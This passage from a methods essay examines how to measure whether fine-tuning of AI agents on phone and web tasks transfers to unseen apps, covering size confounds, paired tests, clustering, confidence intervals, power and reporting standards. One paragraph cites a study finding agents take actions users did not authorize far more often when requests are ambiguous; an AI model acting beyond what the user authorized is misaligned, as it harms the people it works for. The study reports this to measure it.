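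Finally, a model's size, training data and release date tend to change together. Lù and Reddy compared their models with published results for older ones, collected with the same agent software. Llama 3.1 405B has 15 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-27B but completed 22.6% of WebArena's tasks, against 41.5% for the Qwen model. Llama also scored below the fine-tuned 9B model on the three other benchmarks for which it has results. The comparison isn't exact, because the software had changed slightly in the 6 to 12 months between the tests, and only 147 of the 185 longer ServiceNow tasks were the same. But these differences can hardly explain the much larger model's 19-point deficit. When a large model does well on unseen tasks, its size may therefore contribute less than other factors.

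### A comparison with four models

To separate the effects of size and fine-tuning, researchers would need to test a small and a large model from one family, each with and without the same fine-tuning, on seen and unseen tasks. In this invented example, the usual published comparison would include only the two middle rows.

| Model | Seen tests | Unseen tests, if the gain transfers | Unseen tests, if it doesn't |
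|---|---|---|---|
| Small, base | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Small, fine-tuned | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Large, base | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| Large, fine-tuned | 80% | 65% | 45% |

The middle rows are the same in both cases. The fine-tuned small model scores 20 points higher than the large model on seen tasks and 15 points lower on unseen ones, and its score drops by 40 points from seen to unseen tasks, compared with 5 for the large model. But fine-tuning tripled the small model's success on unseen tasks in the first case and had no effect on it in the second. A developer would need to know which case applies, because fine-tuning the large model is the best choice in the first but would help only with familiar tasks in the second.

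The fourth model shows whether size changes how much of the training transfers. On unseen tests, the quantity of interest is

$$(\text{large, tuned} - \text{large, base}) - (\text{small, tuned} - \text{small, base})$$

The larger model's gain minus the smaller model's is zero in both columns, since fine-tuning adds 20 percentage points to each model in one and nothing in the other. A positive value would mean that the larger model transfers more of its training to new tasks. Measured in log-odds, however, the small model gained more, because going from 10% to 30% is a bigger gain than going from 45% to 65%.

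Comparing each fine-tuned model with its own base also reduces the problem of undisclosed training data, because whatever the model already knew affects both scores. Some of the problem remains, since a model that already knows the unseen apps has less to gain. Giving both models the same fine-tuning is easier with SFT, where they can imitate identical trajectories. In RL, each model learns from its own attempts, and a larger model will usually have more successes to learn from.

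### Studies that come close

The experiments by Xi and colleagues in five text environments follow this design, though with models of only 3 and 7 billion parameters. Averaging over the environments gives these scores:

| Model | Before training | After training, same environment | After training, other environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 25.7 | 76.4 | 29.0 |
| 7B | 37.4 | 78.9 | 40.8 |

The 7B model led the 3B model by 11.7 points before training. After training, it led by 2.5 points in the training environment and by 11.8 in unseen ones. The untrained 7B model beat the trained 3B model by 8 points in unseen environments but trailed it by 39 in the 3B model's training environment. Each environment serves as both a training environment and an unseen one, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

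The simple conclusion is nearly right here, because the larger model kept its full advantage in unseen environments, while most of the gain from training was lost. But training still added a little over 3 points to each model in those environments. Comparing the trained 3B model with the untrained 7B model would not have shown this.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, found the same pattern across a wider range of sizes. Their models predict what people choose in psychology experiments and aren't agents. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models, from 1 to 8 billion, on choices from 160 experiments, then tested them on new participants in those experiments and on 18 new experiments. They measured accuracy in nats, where an improvement of 0.1 means the model gave about 10% more probability,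 on average, to the choice a person made. The table shows how much better a model with ten times as many parameters did.

| Family | Familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, before fine-tuning | 0.062 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3, after | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Llama, before | 0.177 | 0.204 |
| Llama, after | 0.026 | 0.172 |

After fine-tuning, the large models were barely better than the small ones on familiar experiments, but their lead on new experiments was almost as large as before. So on new experiments, fine-tuning improved the large models nearly as much as the small ones.

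Oh and Gobet trained six more models from two other families but mostly left them out of this analysis. In those families, the larger models are also newer and can read longer inputs. One of the older models lost 39.6% of the trials because the records didn't fit within its input limit, compared with 2.5% for most of the others. In a comparison within those families, the benefits of reading longer inputs would have looked like benefits of size.

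All 14 fine-tuned models beat the best untuned one, Qwen3-14B, on familiar experiments, but only three did on new ones. The scores on familiar experiments were close together partly because people's choices are only partly predictable, which limits how high any model can score. Xi and colleagues' trained agents also scored near the maximum in most environments. When a small fine-tuned model matches a large one on a familiar benchmark, the benchmark may be too easy to show a difference between them.

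Among studies of multimodal agents, Lù and Reddy's comes closest to the full design. They used the same trajectories to train models of 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. On the four benchmarks other than WebArena, training added an average of 7.9 points to the 2B model, 6.2 to the 4B model and 9.2 to the 9B model, so the gain didn't rise steadily with size. But nearly all of the 2B model's gain came from MiniWoB, whose pages are tiny. On the other three benchmarks, the average gains were 1.6, 6.3 and 10.4 points, which suggests that more of the training transfers to realistic websites when the model is larger. The 2B model also gained least on WebArena itself, so it may just have learned less. The 4B and 9B models gained about the same on WebArena, so the difference between them on the other benchmarks is better evidence that transfer improves with size. Fine-tuning the 27B model on the same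 data would show whether the pattern continues.

Fine-tuning seems to help agents of different sizes. *Agent Data Protocol* (2025) reports that models trained on a mixture of agent datasets beat their base models at every size tested, but that result doesn't separate familiar tasks from unfamiliar ones.

The quality of the base model can matter even when size hardly changes. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B on the same demonstrations with the same settings. Every demonstration showed a program solving an easy version of a puzzle. Across seven tasks, the older model succeeded 59% of the time on the easy versions and the newer model 64%. On harder versions, with larger mazes or more puzzle pieces, the newer model succeeded nearly twice as often as the older one. In the block-tower experiments by Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, which used the same two models,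 the newer one also transferred more of what it had learned.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a stronger base model generalizes better after fine-tuning. This describes the result fairly, but the experiment compares only the fine-tuned versions. The newer model may have learned more from the demonstrations, or it may already have been better at hard puzzles before fine-tuning.

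## How much a small held-out set can show

Many of the gains and drops compared so far were measured on a few dozen test tasks, so small gains can be luck. The 8.3-point gain in unseen apps on AndroidWorld-Generalization, for example, comes from 48 tasks. An agent's choices vary between attempts, so it would often get a different score if it repeated the same test, and a different set of 48 tasks would change the score again.

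### Four more tasks out of 48

Gu and colleagues tested each of 16 templates with three random seeds and averaged the success rates for the three seeds. Each seed produces one instance of every template, so this average equals the share of all 48 instances completed. A gain of 8.3 points is four instances, from about 9 before RL to 13 afterwards. (The 15.7-point gain on new templates doesn't correspond to a whole number of that test's 54 instances, though it would match eight out of 51.)

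Both versions of the model attempted the same tasks, so it is natural to compare them task by task. McNemar's test does this using only the tasks on which their outcomes differed. If training had no effect, each of these tasks would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The p-value is the probability that, in that case, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

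The paper gives only averages, but gains must exceed losses by four. In the most favorable case, the model gained four tasks and lost none, and the p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 0.125$. Any losses make the evidence weaker:

| Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.39 |
| 13 | 9 | 0.52 |

The last row is the most mixed result possible, in which the trained model failed all nine tasks it had completed before training. The gain isn't significant in any of these cases.

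Small test sets can still establish large gains. When the agent trained in the MobileGym simulator moved to a physical phone, it completed 43 of 59 tasks, and its base model completed 19. Even the most mixed split, with 40 gains and 16 losses, has a p-value of about 0.002. (No significance test corrects for the way the researchers selected those tasks.)

### Sixteen templates and five apps

McNemar's test assumes that the tasks are independent, but these 48 are three versions each of 16 templates. A model that learns to delete recipes by searching for them will probably complete all three versions of the recipe-deletion template. The four extra successes could be three versions of one template and one of another. Counted by template, that would be two improvements and no declines, with a p-value of 0.5.

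Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect:

$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of instances per template, and $\rho$ measures how similar the results are within a template, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). When two models are compared, $\rho$ describes the changes in outcome between them. Dividing the number of tasks by $D$ gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative. With three instances per template, the 48 tasks are as informative as 24 independent ones if $\rho$ is 0.5, and 16 if $\rho$ is 1.

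Tasks in the same app also share screens and controls. The five apps contribute 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 of the 48 tasks. When groups differ in size, $m$ becomes a weighted average, $\sum m_a^2 / \sum m_a$, which is about 16 here. Even a slight similarity within apps ($\rho = 0.1$) would then make the 48 tasks equivalent to about 19 independent tasks. If all the tasks in each app improved or declined together, the 48 would be equivalent to about three.

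Clustering increases the uncertainty in a score much more on some benchmarks than on others. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for several language-model benchmarks. A standard error measures the typical size of the random error in a score. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, accounting for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, about what 1,000 independent questions would give. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by only 10%.

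Tran and colleagues set a good example for agent studies when they measured the effect of giving agents a list of sub-goals. The overall gain was 3.2 points, with a p-value below 0.001 from McNemar's test on individual attempts. When they resampled whole groups of attempts by the same agent in the same app, the 95% interval for the gain ran from 0.3 to 6.1 points, which barely excludes zero.

More attempts add little precision if they repeat the same few templates. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) examines how often agents take actions the user did not authorize, using 2,211 attempts by 11 models on 201 tasks from 47 templates. Unauthorized actions were 30.3 percentage points more common when the request was ambiguous, but resampling whole templates gave a 95% interval of 9.7 to 53.1 points. Only 45 of the tasks were ambiguous, and at four or five tasks per template, that is roughly ten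 templates.

### Intervals for small test sets

An interval is usually more informative than a p-value because it shows which true success rates fit the result. The common formula for a 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate and $n$ the number of tasks. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that the average of many independent results varies roughly along a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred test items.

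The formula estimates random variation from the observed rate, so the interval has zero width if an agent fails every task. Both MobileGym models failed all 15 of the additional tasks tried on the phone, so the formula would put their true success rates on such tasks at exactly 0%. The interval can also include impossible rates, such as −3%, when the observed rate is close to 0% or 100%.

The intervals are also too narrow in less extreme cases. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known success rates and found that, with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, were also too narrow.

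Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for a single success rate. It contains every true rate $p$ for which the observed rate would be within 1.96 standard errors, calculating the standard error from $p$ itself instead of from the observed rate. With $z = 1.96$, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

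For 0 successes in 15 attempts, this gives a range from 0% to 20%, which is a much more sensible conclusion than certainty.

They also recommend a Bayesian method that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, then updates on the results. After $S$ successes in $n$ tasks, the true success rate has a Beta distribution with parameters $1 + S$ and $1 + n - S$. For 9 and 13 successes out of 48, this method gives about an 83% probability that RL improved Gu and colleagues' model in unseen apps, with a 95% interval for the gain of roughly −8 to 24 percentage points.

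The gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Given the 21.8-point gain on new instances, the true transfer ratio, estimated at 0.38, could be anywhere from below 0 to slightly above 1. This calculation ignores the pairing of tasks, which would probably narrow the interval, and the clustering, which would widen it.

Clustered standard errors don't fix the common formula when there are few clusters, and five apps are few enough for this to matter. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, the clustered intervals were also too narrow on small sets. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate was accurate at every size they tested.

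### When a drop isn't significant

The FingerTip 20K results raise the opposite problem, because the encouraging result would be no change in accuracy on unseen scenarios. Yang and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model correctly predicted what the user wanted in 19.9% of episodes in the original test set and 14.2% of 106 episodes from unseen apps. They describe the declines on unseen users, apps and requests as "not particularly severe".

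The 14.2% is 15 episodes out of 106, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from 8.8% to 22.0%. That range includes the original rate of 19.9%, so performance may not have fallen, but it also includes 10%, about half the original rate. All 106 episodes come from seven apps, which adds uncertainty. If the correlation between outcomes within an app is $\rho = 0.1$, the episodes give about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 7% and 27%.

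The 106 episodes were part of the original test set of 1,000, so it is better to compare them with the other 894. The model succeeded in about 20.6% of those, which makes the observed drop 6.4 points. Combining the Wilson intervals for the two groups gives a 95% interval from a 2-point rise to a 12-point drop, without accounting for clustering.

Finding no significant drop in unseen apps doesn't show that the skill transferred, because a small test can miss a large drop. A test with ten episodes would almost never find a significant drop, however badly the agent generalized. With 106 episodes, the true drop would have to be about 11 points, more than half the model's success rate, to be detected 80% of the time.

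An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the true difference is at least as large as a chosen margin and trying to rule this out. Researchers set the margin before running the test, as the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then calculate a 90% interval for the difference and claim equivalence only if the whole interval is within the margin in both directions. For a claim that performance held up, only the upper limit on the drop matters (this is a non-inferiority test). A small held-out set makes either claim harder to support because it widens the interval.

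If Yang and colleagues had chosen a margin of 5 points, the claim that performance was unchanged would fail, because the 90% interval for the drop runs from about 0 to 12 points. The claim would pass with a margin of 12 points, but that margin would treat an agent's performance as unchanged even after it had lost more than half its successes. Researchers therefore have to choose the margin before they see the results. If the true drop were zero, they would need about 700 independent episodes from unseen apps to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point drop.

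*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets equivalence limits in advance and also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. A developer of phone agents could do the same by running the base model twice on the held-out tasks. If the second run passes six tasks that the first failed and fails two that it passed, the same changes after fine-tuning are little evidence of improvement.

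A successful equivalence test would only put an upper bound on the drop. Showing that fine-tuning helped in unseen apps would also require the base model's score on those apps.

### How many tasks would be enough

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. For McNemar's test, the number of independent tasks needed is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{d} + z_\beta\sqrt{d - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

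where $\delta$ is the true gain and $d$ is the share of tasks whose outcome changes in either direction. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$.

If the true gain is 8.3 points and a quarter of the tasks change outcome, then

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times 0.493\right)^2}{0.0833^2} \approx 280$$

The assumption that a quarter of outcomes change is plausible. In Tran and colleagues' experiment with sub-goals, 458 of 2,285 paired attempts (20%) changed outcome. That rate would lower the number of tasks needed to about 225.

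AndroidWorld is far too small to supply either number. With three instances per template and $\rho = 0.5$, matching 280 independent tasks would take 560 instances from about 187 templates, and AndroidWorld has only 116. Gu and colleagues list the small number of apps and templates as a limitation of their benchmark.

With 48 independent tasks and the same assumptions, a true gain of 8.3 points would be significant only about 13% of the time. If 12 tasks change outcome, the result is significant only if at least ten improve and at most two get worse. That is an apparent gain of at least 16.7 points, twice the true one, so a reader who sees only the significant results from tests this small will overestimate how well training transfers. The smallest true gain that 48 tasks can detect with 80% power is about 20 points.

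Repeating each task helps up to a point. Miller gives a more general formula for models that attempt each task several times:

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta\right)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

$K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of attempts per task by models A and B, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances between attempts at the same task. The remaining term, $\omega^2$, is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the models. More attempts shrink the $\sigma^2$ terms but leave $\omega^2$ unchanged.

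In Miller's example with 198 tasks, increasing the attempts per task from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With 48 tasks and the same variances, no number of attempts can lower it below 13.5 points. The variances are illustrative rather than measured on agents, but any benchmark has such a limit if training improves performance on some tasks more than others.

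An agent's score varies from run to run, even on larger benchmarks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software repair tasks. Success rates from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. This kind of noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so it would be about three times as large on 48 similar tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine full runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

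Comparing many models at once creates more chances for a false alarm. A table with 13 agents contains 78 comparisons, and about four would be significant at the 5% level even if all the agents were equally good. In *evalci*, a software library for such tests, Chandrahas (2026) corrected for this when comparing nine language models in a published ranking on the MMLU test. Three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were not significant, even though MMLU has 14,042 questions. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, and comparing the models question by question might have separated more of them.

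### Uncertainty that more test tasks don't remove

Testing one trained model on a thousand tasks in the same five apps would measure its performance in those apps very precisely. It would show little about the training method's general effect, because training also involves chance. The actions the model randomly samples during RL determine which attempts succeed and therefore what it learns. The standard deviations that Gu and colleagues report, such as the 8.2 points on their best AndroidWorld score of 49.1%, measure variation across three sets of test instances rather than across repeated training runs.

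The model trained with PPO also gained 8.3 points in unseen apps, which is one mildly reassuring piece of evidence about repeated training. But both runs used the same base model and the same 48 tasks, so if the base model was unlucky on its attempts, both gains are too high. Exact matches are also fairly common on a test where scores can only move in steps of 2.1 points.

The number of held-out apps is probably a bigger limitation. Tran and colleagues found that a single agent's success rate typically had a standard deviation of 20 to 37 points across new apps. With that much variation, the average over five randomly chosen apps has a standard error of 9 to 17 points, no matter how many tasks each app contributes. Gains may vary less than success rates, because a difficult app lowers scores both before and after training, but five apps are still very few.

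Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the held-out tasks biases that score upward. Suppose a developer saves ten equally good checkpoints, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, which is plausible for 48 tasks. The highest of the ten scores will be 7.7 points too high on average, which is nearly the whole gain in unseen apps. Real checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the bias would usually be smaller. Gu and colleagues tested their saved checkpoints only after training had finished, which kept the test tasks out of training but would not prevent anyone from picking the best point on the resulting curve.

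The choice of which apps to hold out also matters. Gu and colleagues tested one of the 6,188 possible ways to choose five apps from their 17. Matching the average difficulty of the training and test tasks rules out some unrepresentative choices, but it does not control how closely the test apps resemble the training apps.

Rotating the held-out apps would reduce this problem. Researchers could divide the 17 apps into four groups and train four models, each with a different group held out, so that every app is held out once. The test would then cover 78 templates and 234 instances instead of 16 and 48. Four runs of 500 training steps should take about as much compute as Gu and colleagues' main experiment, which ran for 2,000 steps and took about 480 GPU hours. The four results would show how much the gain depends on the choice of apps, although they would not be fully independent because the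 training sets overlap.

Rotation can't make the apps representative of everything on people's phones. The standard formulas treat the test tasks as a random sample from a larger population, an assumption Miller states. But AndroidWorld chose its apps partly because scripts could reset them and check the results. A confidence interval from such a test applies, at best, to similar apps.

### How many tasks existing benchmarks need

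In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) used published results from benchmark leaderboards. For each pair of agents on a leaderboard, Huang revealed the task results in random order and checked how many were needed to support the same conclusion as the full benchmark about which agent was better.

The procedure reached a verdict only if at least 95% of resamples gave the same verdict and the revealed tasks covered each group, such as each software project, roughly in proportion. Otherwise, the comparison stayed unresolved. Huang considered a number of tasks sufficient if the rate of wrong verdicts was at most 5% in either direction and no more than a quarter of comparisons were unresolved.

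| Benchmark | Type of task | Total tasks | Share needed | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Operating simulated apps through code | 585 | 15% | About 88 |
| tau-bench | Serving simulated customers with tools | 278 | 25% | About 70 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | About 496 | 90% | About 446 |
| SWE-bench Lite | Software repair | 300 | Over 95% | Over 285 |

Because the range is wide, no fixed number or percentage of tasks is enough for every benchmark. The required share also depends on the question. On SWE-bench Lite, determining whether one agent beats another by more than 10 points takes 35% of the tasks, while determining which is better by any margin takes more than 95%.

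With a random quarter of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, 94% of the comparisons were unresolved, probably more because of the coverage rule than because the agents were close. One agent leads by more than 10 points in 54 of the 78 pairs, about the same share as on AppWorld (108 of 153). But a random quarter of the tasks will often contain too few from one of the software projects, and the rule then blocks any verdict.

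The rule guards against a real danger. On tau-bench, running the cheapest quarter of tasks first cost only 11.5% as much as running them all, but it always left some types of task underrepresented and sometimes led to the wrong verdict. A held-out set in which half the tasks come from a recipe app has a similar weakness.

Huang measures how well a partial test agrees with the full benchmark, but not how many tasks it takes to predict performance on new ones, a limit Huang states explicitly. The full benchmark is itself a sample, so a partial test can match its result exactly and still be wrong about unseen apps. The analysis also doesn't include AndroidWorld. Its most useful idea for research on transfer is to treat "unresolved" as an ordinary outcome. Whether performance held up in FingerTip's unseen apps is unresolved, and so is the size of the gain on AndroidWorld-Generalization.

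### What a transfer claim should report

A claim that fine-tuning transfers to unseen scenarios should come with:

- the base and fine-tuned models' scores on both familiar and unseen tests, as counts as well as percentages
- the number of tasks gained and lost, with a paired test and an interval for the gain
- the number of templates and apps behind the test tasks, the results for each app, and an interval that accounts for the grouping
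- the number of training runs and the number of attempts per task
- how the researchers chose the held-out apps and the checkpoint, and whether the test results influenced either choice
- the smallest gain that the test could reliably detect
- for a claim that performance held up, the margin and the date on which the researchers set it

Reporting counts also makes errors easier to catch. For carrying out tasks, FingerTip reports 13.2% on 126 episodes from unseen users and 12.7% on 106 episodes from unseen apps. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of episodes, but both would if they were swapped.
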